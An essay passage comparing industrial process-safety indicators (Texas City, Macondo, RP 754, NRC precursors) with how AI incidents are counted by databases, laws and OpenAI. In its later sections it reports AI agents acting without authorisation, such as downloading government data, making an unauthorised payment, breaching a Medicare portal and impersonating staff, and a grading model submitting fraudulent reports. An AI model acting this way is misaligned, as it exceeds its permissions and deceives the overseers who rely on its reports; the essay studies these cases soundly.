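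HSE saw part of this problem. For pipes, pumps and tanks, it rejected the popular measure of inspections completed on schedule and preferred the share of equipment that performs to specification when inspected. This measure is closer to what the company wants, and calculating it requires inspection results. But someone willing to sign for a test that wasn't done would presumably also be willing to record a pass. The only real protection is to have someone independent repeat a sample of the tests, as the Baker Panel's consultants in effect did at Cherry Point.

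The guide also sensibly advises that the management team, rather than the person who does the work, should decide how much slippage is acceptable. For companies with several sites, HSE suggests a traffic light for each control that turns red for the whole organisation if any one site is red. BP instead combined its refineries' data, which could hide a problem at one of them. The drawback of HSE's approach is that a large company's top light would often be red. With 20 installations, each independently red 5% of the time, it would be red nearly two-thirds of the time, and executives might learn to ignore it.

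Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters, doubts that the terms "leading" and "lagging" are much use here. In a 2009 article, he argued that neither the Baker Panel nor HSE used the terms consistently, and that companies should care less about the labels than about whether an indicator shows how well their controls are working.

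HSE's guide uses the terms "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. It says that leading indicators reveal faults found during routine checks and lagging indicators reveal faults found after something has gone wrong. But it counts an alarm that fails a routine test towards the lagging indicator for alarms, and a pump that fails a routine inspection towards the leading indicator for maintenance. The confusion does little harm inside one plant where everyone knows what the number means. It matters more when a company tells the public that it tracks leading indicators, since the phrase could cover small leaks, failed tests or training courses attended.

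### The four tiers of Recommended Practice 754

Indicators built around one plant's hazards are hard to compare between plants, which was one reason executives liked injury rates. In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a common standard. API published the first edition of Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. The fourth and current edition, published in August 2026, keeps the same four tiers, according to API (2026).

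| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A tower overflows, and the vapour ignites and kills a worker |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A pipe joint leaks 60 kg of flammable gas outdoors in an hour, and the gas blows away |
| 3 | Challenges to the barriers that stop short of Tiers 1 and 2 | The level in a tower passes its safe limit, and an automatic shutdown stops the feed |
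| 4 | Weaknesses in operating discipline and management | Technicians are late with 12 of 100 alarm tests |

API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) sets out the third edition's criteria for the top two tiers. A release belongs in Tier 1 if it kills a worker or keeps one off work, puts a member of the public in hospital, forces the surrounding community to evacuate or take shelter, or causes a fire or explosion with at least $100,000 of direct damage. A large enough release also belongs in Tier 1 even if it has no such consequences. The outdoor threshold in any one hour is 500 kg for flammable gas and 5 kg for the most poisonous substances, and indoor thresholds are a tenth of the outdoor ones. Tier 2 starts at a recordable injury, $2,500 of fire damage or, for flammable gas outdoors, 50 kg. The fourth edition adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation and changes how companies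 assess releases that don't ignite.

Texas City's 2004 record would have looked very different under these rules. BP's injury rate that year included the burns and the fatal fall but not the furnace fire. RP 754 would have excluded the fall, because it leaves out slips, trips and falls unless they are connected with a release. The fire would have been a Tier 1 event. The burns would have been too, because API counts a release of any material and specifically lists steam and hot water, which settles whether such burns count, a point the CSB had to argue.

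The standard also makes the count depend less on luck. A relief valve discharge is a Tier 1 event if it is large enough and forms a flammable cloud at ground level, whether or not anyone is there. The earlier vapour clouds from the Texas City blowdown stack, if they were large enough, would have been in the same tier as the explosion.

Companies turn the counts into rates per 200,000 hours worked, as they do with injuries. API chose hours because every company has the figure, although process hazards don't depend on hours worked the way cuts and sprains do. A highly automated unit with few workers will have a higher rate than a unit with many workers and the same number of events. The guide leaves out hours spent on major construction projects, which would otherwise lower a refinery's rate and make it look safer.

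Small numbers are a bigger difficulty. A refinery with 4 million hours worked a year and one Tier 1 event has a rate of 0.05. By the same calculation as for injuries, one event in a year is compatible with a long-run average from one in 40 years to more than five a year. The Tier 1 rate is therefore useful for the whole industry but gives very little information about one refinery in one year. The rate also counts an explosion that kills 15 people as one event, though API collects a severity score for each Tier 1 event.

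The lower tiers should help with this, since they contain more events. But API (2024) regards Tiers 3 and 4 as too specific to each site to standardise. Companies have to use them, but each company defines its own, and API's annual survey collects only Tiers 1 and 2. The CSB had asked for both leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting. API classifies Tiers 1 and 2, which it considers suitable for publication, as lagging indicators, and Tiers 3 and 4, which stay inside the company, as leading. API's concern about comparability is reasonable, since 12 late tests may be trivial at one refinery and serious at another. But as a result, neighbours and investors learn about the releases without learning about the condition of the alarms.

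### The pyramid again

The tiers form another pyramid, with Tier 1 at the top. It is better than the one Heinrich's critics objected to, because it excludes slips and every level concerns material that escaped or could have escaped. An overfilled tower that shuts down automatically can have the same cause as one that overflows.

The Tier 2 count still combines different hazards, such as leaking pump seals, corroded pipes and overfilled towers. If a refinery replaces its pump seals, the count may fall sharply while the risk of overfilling a tower stays the same, just as preventing slips in a warehouse does little to prevent forklift accidents.

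There is little published evidence that the lower tiers predict the top one. API's survey can't provide any for Tiers 3 and 4 because it doesn't collect data on them. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's training material, *Process Safety Metrics*, advises companies to test their own Tier 3 and 4 indicators for "leading value". This is good advice but hard to follow, because a refinery with a Tier 1 event every two years has only five in a decade to compare with all its records of late tests. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) warns that neither lagging nor leading process safety metrics will necessarily predict future accidents, though it considers both vital for understanding a plant's condition.

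The case for the lower tiers therefore rests mainly on engineering. Engineering knowledge is enough to justify repairing a jammed alarm, but a correlation would be needed to say that a refinery with 5% of its tests overdue is safer than one with 10%, or to tell a board of directors that a falling Tier 3 count means a falling risk of explosion.

### Scoring an event by how close it came

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) weighs events instead of just counting them. Its Accident Sequence Precursor Program estimates the probability that an event would have gone on to damage the reactor core. The program grew out of an expert committee's 1978 recommendation that the agency analyse potential forerunners of severe accidents, which became more urgent the next year when part of a reactor core melted in the Three Mile Island accident.

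Power companies have to report certain failures and shutdowns. A contractor screens the reports, and NRC analysts take the remaining cases and a computer model of the plant concerned. The model contains the combinations of failures that lead to core damage, with a probability for each failure. The analysts set whatever failed in the real event to "failed", leave everything else at its usual reliability and recalculate. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines two scores, which can be written like this:

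CCDP = P(core damage | the event that happened and the equipment that had failed)

ΔCDP = P(core damage during the period | equipment degraded) − P(core damage during the same period | equipment normal)

The conditional core damage probability is for events such as a sudden shutdown or a loss of power. A second measure is for periods when equipment was out of action but no such event occurred. When the probabilities are small, the second measure is roughly the increase in yearly risk multiplied by the fraction of a year the increase lasted.

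A hypothetical plant loses its outside power supply. Core damage follows only if two emergency generators and a steam-driven pump all fail. If each generator fails one time in 20 and the pump one time in 100, the score is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 40,000. If one generator had been dismantled for maintenance, the score would be 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000. A simple count would give the two events equal weight.

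If a broken generator raises a plant's yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and nobody notices for 96 days, the second formula gives a score of 2/100,000 × 96/365, or about 5 in a million.

An event that scores at least 1 in a million is normally a precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. In July 2024, unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and backup feedwater pumps started. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives this event a score of 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000. The worst score since the 1990s was for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors found cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. Combined with possible faults in the emergency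 cooling, this scored 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170, which is 1,500 times the South Texas score.

That difference shows how misleading a plain count can be even when every event is relevant. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each of the two carries about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. Halving the number of other precursors would have removed less than a fifth of the total risk.

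The scores depend on the quality of the NRC's plant models, most of which do not include fires or floods inside the plant. Analysts have to estimate those risks separately, often qualitatively. The label "precursor" can also be somewhat arbitrary. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused a shutdown that scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than the South Texas score. It did not count as a precursor because the NRC raises the threshold for shutdowns at some plants to match the score of a standard, fairly common kind of failure. Waterford's threshold was three times the event's score.

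Comparisons over long periods are also difficult because the NRC has changed its screening rules and models. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, gives figures for 1969 to 2005. Of 63,005 events and conditions that went through the process, 262 scored above 1 in a million and 166 scored above 1 in 10,000. The last decade had only two in the higher group. American reactors have probably become much safer, but because of the changes in screening and modeling, the drop from 166 to 2 overstates how much the reactors themselves improved. The NRC interprets the lack of any rising trend since 2015 as a sign that its oversight is effective, but with only two events in the higher group in ten years, it could hardly have detected a trend in the most important events.

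A refinery could use the same idea. By the earlier arithmetic for the tower, a startup with too much liquid would be scored as having a 1 in 400 chance of an overflow if the alarm worked and a 1 in 20 chance if the alarm had jammed. With scores like these, it would have been hard to call Texas City's repeated high levels normal. However, the refinery would need a model of every dangerous unit, and refineries have many more kinds of unit than nuclear plants do.

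### The Macondo blowout

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

The CSB also investigated this accident and devoted part of the third volume of its report, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), to safety indicators. It found an organisational culture that, in the words of its overview, "focused more on personal safety and behavioral observations than on major accident prevention". Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* (2012) reported the investigators' preliminary finding that trade associations and American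 regulators, like BP and Transocean, judged offshore safety largely by injuries and deaths.

Even after the deaths at Macondo, Transocean continued to judge its safety by its injury rate and a measure of how severe its incidents could have been. In 2011 it told its shareholders that, apart from those deaths, 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history by these measures. Executives received safety bonuses on that basis, and several later gave the money to the victims' families.

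The CSB's investigators suggested measuring whether crews checked safety-critical equipment on time and how they responded when a well began to get out of control, according to Insurance Journal (2012). At least one such measurement was available at Macondo. Six weeks before the blowout, fluid from the rock had entered the same well, and the crew had taken about half an hour to notice. Like the high levels at Texas City, this was a precursor, and a company tracking response times would have had to investigate it.

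It might not have prevented the disaster. The crew misread a pressure test on the last day and believed that cement had sealed the well. The slow response in March was a reason for better training, which might have led someone to question the test, but this is speculative. The CSB also recommended independent checks of the critical equipment, with companies tracking every failure to comply as a process safety indicator (CSB). This would make it harder to sign for tests that nobody had done.

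### BP's counts and the Toledo fire

The Baker Panel told BP in 2007 to develop an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety. In October 2009 OSHA proposed a further $87 million in fines, then a record, mostly because BP still had not fixed hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP did change its reporting substantially. It now publishes its Tier 1 and Tier 2 events every year and uses them in setting annual bonuses.

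BP's annual reports show 74 Tier 1 events in 2010, 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013. Some of this decline was surely a real improvement, but these are counts, not rates, and BP was selling assets to pay for Macondo. In 2013 it sold two of its American refineries, including Texas City. Selling sites where leaks occur can lower a company's count even if the sites it keeps are no safer.

The later figures offer a rough test of the new pyramid. Between 2016 and 2022, BP's Tier 2 events fell from 84 to 33, a drop of about 60%. Tier 1 events rose from 16 to 17, whereas a proportional drop would have left about six. The comparison is flawed because BP's business and API's definitions both changed in those years, and 16 is a small starting number. Still, it does not support the idea that preventing smaller releases reduces larger ones at the same rate.

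The gap may also exist because small releases are easier than explosions to leave out of the count. Someone has to estimate how much gas escaped, and staff whose bonus depends on the total have a reason to put it at 48 kg, just under the threshold, rather than 52 kg. There is no evidence that BP's staff did this. But any company that pays people for a lower count can expect events near the threshold to go unreported first, which would appear from outside as a drop in Tier 2 with no change in Tier 1.

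On 20 September 2022, a fire killed two BP employees, who were brothers, at the Ohio refinery that BP ran as a joint venture with Husky. Liquid naphtha, a flammable hydrocarbon, had overflowed from a tower into a drum meant for fuel gas. When the brothers opened valves to drain the drum, the naphtha ran onto the ground and its vapour ignited. The CSB reported in 2024 that the refinery had relied too heavily on people to prevent an overflow, and that a flood of alarms had made it harder for operators to understand what was going wrong.

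This was the Toledo refinery, whose operators had harshly judged management's commitment to process safety in the Baker Panel's 2006 survey. The survey came 16 years before the accident, too early to count as a prediction. The resemblance to Texas City is more striking. In both accidents, a tower overflowed, no automatic system stopped it, and operators were working from confusing instruments. Thorough lessons from Texas City had been available to BP in the 17 years between the two accidents.

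BP's combined total of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events fell from 62 in 2021 to 50 in 2022, including the fire. One accident can't prove that the indicators are useless, since even a very safe company with many sites would have some accidents. But the total covered refineries, platforms and pipelines around the world, so it couldn't show whether a tower in Ohio had a working safeguard against overflow. That information belonged in Tiers 3 and 4, which BP doesn't have to publish. BP sold its share of the refinery in early 2023. The combined total was 39 that year and 38 in 2024.

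## What counts of AI incidents record

Oil companies that publish their Tier 1 events count releases above the same thresholds. There is no agreed standard like this for artificial intelligence. An AI incident is broadly an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, but the two main public databases, the laws in California, New York and the European Union, and the record kept by OpenAI all use different criteria for what counts.

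### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an online archive that opened in 2020. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules. The source must describe a specific event and support it with adequate evidence, and the event must have harmed or nearly harmed someone or something. The editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They count each event as one incident, even if several articles cover it or a lawsuit follows.

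The harm can be small, such as an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that a lawyer had to correct. Wrong chatbot answers that nobody relied on usually don't count as incidents, and neither do errors that occur only in testing. If a danger hasn't yet led to an event, the editors file it separately as an "issue".

The AIID counts near misses, which it calls near harm, but only when something outside the system prevented the harm. It would count a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. By contrast, an automatic shutdown that stops a tower from overfilling is a typical Tier 3 event under the oil industry's Recommended Practice 754. The AIID's rule makes sense for an archive of harms, because otherwise every dangerous request that a chatbot refused might count. But the rule excludes most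 cases where a safeguard was needed and worked.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the number of incidents recorded by the AI Incident Database (AIID) as 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. TechRound gives 346 for 2025, from an analysis by the news site Cybernews. The database's editors keep adding older events, so the total for a past year depends on when somebody looks it up. By mid-November 2026 the newest entry was number 1828, which is only roughly the total because the editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

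*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the entries added from February to April by type of harm, and Atherton's next roundup does the same for May to July. The categories changed slightly between the two, so the table combines a few of them.

| Type of harm | Added February–April 2026 | Added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and consumer fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political manipulation | 16 | 25 |
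| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Other economic harms and profiling | 3 | 5 |
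| Total | 109 | 148 |

Atherton warns that clusters of similar entries partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurred, so these counts may not show a surge in political manipulation or robot accidents. Of the 25 political entries in the second batch, 14 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press, collecting cases that the international media had missed. Many of the entries also concern old incidents, including one in this batch about an earthquake warning system that failed in Turkey in 2023.

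### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of editors to identify AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that describe the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and if those labels differ from the event's label, the monitor uses the most common one.

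The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to a violation of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, or harm to people's health, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these.

Almost anything can be a plausible route to harm, so the hazard label is broad. On 13 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a speech in Dublin as a hazard. In the speech, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others warned about superintelligent AI. The monitor listed another hazard because the US Federal Reserve had found that market participants worried about AI. No AI system had done anything in either case, so the hazard count can rise because more experts are giving warnings.

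The label "AI incident" is also sometimes doubtful. The monitor classed a Microsoft outage as an AI incident because it affected the company's AI assistant, although Microsoft denied that AI had caused the outage.

By that date the monitor held about 19,027 incidents and hazards. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, so the OECD's software finds about as many incidents in a month as the AIID's editors recorded in all of 2025. The OECD's description of the monitor gives the daily average of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

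Both databases give each event equal weight. In one week in November, the OECD's monitor added a fake photograph of a Spanish politician and a scheme in which North Korean hackers used deepfakes (realistic AI-generated video of people) to steal more than $400 million. Each counts as one incident, much as a death and a broken wrist each counted as one case in BP's injury rate.

### What reaches the news

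The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. Journalists don't choose stories at random, so the subset isn't representative, which makes the omissions matter more.

Deepfakes are very well suited to news coverage because they are public, they often imitate someone famous, and reporters can write about them without access to a company's systems. According to TechRound, they accounted for 179 of the 346 AIID cases from 2025 that Cybernews analysed. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, found that deepfake videos in the AIID now outnumber incidents involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Deepfakes may well be the most common harm from AI, but other harms can be harder to report. If a bank's model wrongly rejects thousands of loan applications, each applicant sees one rejection and may never learn about the others.

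Stanford HAI notes that the AIID leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. The OECD's software processes reports in many languages, which widens its geographic coverage, but it still misses events that nobody has made public. Journalists also move on to new subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall while its incidents increase, if reports about other themes increase faster.

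The most serious gap concerns events inside AI companies. In September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had written to other people's websites. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing websites or running programs. The researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posts were public, but neither database could have recorded them as OpenAI's until somebody identified them.

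### What the law requires companies to report

Laws can require companies to report events they would prefer to keep private. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven ways reporting systems differ, including whether somebody must have been hurt before a company has to report anything.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

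- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
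- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and in doing so demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the last of these covers an event that has hurt nobody. If a thief copies the weights of a leading model, these provisions don't require the company to report the theft until it leads to a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

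New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered more incidents than California's law. It included the theft of model weights and several other events if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been hurt. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and gave it the same threshold of "death or bodily injury" for a loss of control.

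The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice for these models sets the reporting deadlines and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

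| Law | Key threshold | Deadline | Events that harmed nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "death or bodily injury" | 15 days | Only deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| New York, RAISE Act | "death or bodily injury" | 72 hours | Much the same as California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Some cybersecurity breaches and breaches of rights |

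If a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a company that discovers an event late can also report it late. The developer is also the first to judge whether a model's deception has materially increased a catastrophic risk, and may have good reasons to decide that the deception has not.

### OpenAI's own record

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. Misalignment here means a model ignoring its instructions or doing something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

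In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning before it went ahead. In another case, a model being tested made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

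An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The hospital bed case may be the same breach, but OpenAI's report did not name the website.

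Unlike most entries in the public databases, these cases involved no fraudster or careless user, and few of them seem to have done much damage. They matter because a model did something nobody had asked for. A company would rarely have to report such a case under the state laws' thresholds. The fraudulent grading reports come closest, because they could have deceived the developer, but they would qualify only if they also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

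Little of this was visible from outside, as the AIID's figures show. Most of OpenAI's cases happened in May and June, but the number of entries on agents and cybersecurity fell from 12 to 11 in the batch added from May to July. Atherton noted, though, that several developments involving agents in late July came too late for that batch.

OpenAI's count includes only the cases that the company finds and chooses to publish. It added four cases in October, three of which it had not known about until August or September. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations, and has blocked models from the live internet during both. The wider monitoring should raise the number of known cases, while the block should reduce the number that occur. Next year's total could therefore rise or fall whether or not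 the models themselves behave better.

### Totals without a measure of use

The incident databases have no equivalent of the hours worked in an injury rate, because nobody knows how much people use AI systems in total, or even which unit would be best. An hour of conversation with a chatbot and an hour of an agent's work on a company's servers carry very different risks. The recorded total combines three quantities:

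recorded incidents = amount of use × chance of harm per use × share of harmful events that someone records

The AIID's incident count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the chance of harm per use rose or fell. Assuming the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, that chance fell by 22% if use doubled and rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%.

Some researchers divide incident counts by the amount of news instead. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, a presentation on the OECD's monitor, found that incidents had risen in number but remained stable as a share of AI-related news events. According to the monitor's website, the share has fallen. This method helps check whether incidents are rising merely because journalists write more about AI, but the amount of news doesn't measure how much AI is used, since a product launch adds to the news even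 if no one has used the product.

Surveys and tests are better than incident counts for measuring rates because they have a known number of respondents or questions. In a survey described by Stanford HAI, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in each of 2024 and 2025, although those affected tended to report more incidents in 2025. The company Podqi tested how often chatbots recommended fake or risky shops and found rates of 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. The OECD's monitor recorded the whole study as one incident.

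Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a much better measure of exposure. Its cars log every mile, and police and insurers have long recorded how often human drivers crash. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. The AIID added at least six entries about Waymo between May and July, but nobody could tell from those entries alone whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

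Waymo did the analysis itself, and the evidence is strongest for the most common crashes. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have about three fatal accidents over the distance Waymo covered, which is too few for a precise comparison.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said there were no injuries or collisions, so the episode added nothing to its injury crash rate. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by the end of the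 month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

The AIID already had an entry, dated April 2026, about Waymo cars entering closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. A list of incidents can preserve a warning like this even though the list is useless for calculating a rate.

### Four events compared

If a chatbot gives someone the wrong voter registration deadline, that person may check elsewhere and lose nothing, or may miss the chance to vote, but it is hard to see how one such answer could lead to a catastrophe. Deepfake fraud does more harm, taking a family's savings or, in the North Korean scheme, hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is still very unlikely to cause mass casualties.

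An agent that enters a statistics website without permission may do almost no damage, but the same behaviour could be much more serious if the agent entered a power grid's control system. Finally, suppose testers find that a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The test harms nobody, but of the four events it has the clearest connection to a catastrophic AI failure, meaning mass casualties, damage on a similar scale or a lasting loss of human control.

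| | Wrong voting answer | Deepfake fraud | Agent's unauthorised access | Dangerous capability in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Usually little or none | Financial loss, sometimes very large | Often small | None |
| Potential for catastrophe | Very low | Low | Depends on the system entered | High |
| AIID | Only if harm or near harm follows | Yes, if public | If public and at least nearly harmful | At most as an issue |
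| OECD monitor | Possibly, if in the news | Yes, if in the news | Yes, if in the news | As a hazard, if in the news |
| California and New York | No | Very unlikely | Only with severe harm or dangerous deception | Not as an incident |
| EU Act and code | Very unlikely | Only if the harm is serious enough | If it is a serious breach | Not as an incident |
| OpenAI's published cases | No | No | Yes, if its own model did it and it chooses to publish | No |

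The line between the last two events is not always clear. The AIID's newest entry in mid-November concerned agents that Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, was evaluating. The agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. The editors recorded this as an incident because the test had reached a real organisation outside the laboratory. They would normally have left it out if the agents had done the same things to a simulated website.

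The authorities or the public can still learn about a dangerous capability from a developer's risk reports. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and companies that sign the EU's code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks. These documents describe what a model could do, and incident totals don't include them.

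## Whether the Texas City lesson carries over to AI

BP counted injuries because injuries were easy to count, and its executives then treated the count as evidence about explosions. Someone who worries about catastrophic AI failure could make the same complaint about AI incidents. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Most recorded AI incidents have different causes from a catastrophic failure.
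2. Their number is therefore poor evidence about the risk of a catastrophic failure.
3. Attention, money and rules go to whatever people count.
4. These are scarce, so catastrophic risk gets less of them than it otherwise would.

Incident counts might be useless for judging catastrophic risk, as the argument claims, but they would do no damage if nobody with money or power relied on them.

AI incident counts also differ from BP's injury rate in that they are rising and reassure nobody, whereas BP's rate was low and reassured its managers. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the growth from 149 recorded incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025 and treats it as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. That may be true, but a total made up largely of deepfakes and chatbot errors could cause alarm about the wrong thing. BP's mistake would be repeated if the count later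 fell because chatbots made fewer errors and somebody concluded that an AI disaster had become less likely.

### Who has drawn on industrial safety

No one seems to have published the whole argument, but several writers have used parts of it. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) comes closest. It is by a former ExxonMobil engineer and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. It distinguishes evident failures, which people notice in normal operation, from hidden ones, which they don't. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. The jammed alarm at Texas City was a hidden failure, while the injury rate counted only evident ones. The paper mentions neither Texas City nor incident counts, but its distinction explains fairly well why BP's figures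 did not reveal the danger.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of model performance.) They argue that AI developers equate good results on tests of bias, toxicity or alignment with safety. Test scores may resemble BP's injury rate more closely than incident counts do, since companies choose them, publish them and usually see them improve. But Kroll and colleagues would not accept the conclusion that catastrophic risk deserves more attention. They reject the idea of risk "from AI", especially from hypothetical future inventions, when it distracts from how people, companies and machines interact in real systems.

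Other writers have looked to industry for practical methods. The blog post *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering* treats Heinrich's pyramid as the basis of engineering safety, including its claim that fewer near misses lead to fewer major accidents. It asks whether engineers' tools, such as formal studies to identify hazards, could help with AI. Its author is unsure, and suggests that they may suit only fairly predictable systems and not powerful autonomous ones. The post also assumes that AI improves slowly and causes a series of worsening accidents, which give people time to learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes from safety engineering the belief that people can often foresee catastrophes if they learn from near misses. Process safety engineers have also taken an interest in AI. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, from a process safety newsletter, compares humanity's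 possible future to the position of gorillas, which have no say in human decisions about their survival.

### Whether the causes differ

A chatbot might invent a court case that a lawyer then includes in a filing. The developer could prevent this by connecting the model to a legal database and making it check every citation. That would not stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen, because the danger there comes from correct answers, and better accuracy might increase it.

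Deepfakes are a less clear case. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician and someone who asks for help with a biological weapon are both misusing a model, and in both cases the developer could try to make the model refuse. A company that can't stop its image generator from undressing people may also have careless controls on biology. But the controls are different, and a filter that detects nudity doesn't detect instructions for growing a virus. As with slips and explosions, the two share a cause only when it is described too generally for anyone to fix. The incident total also combines other kinds of causes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes six mechanisms behind recorded incidents.

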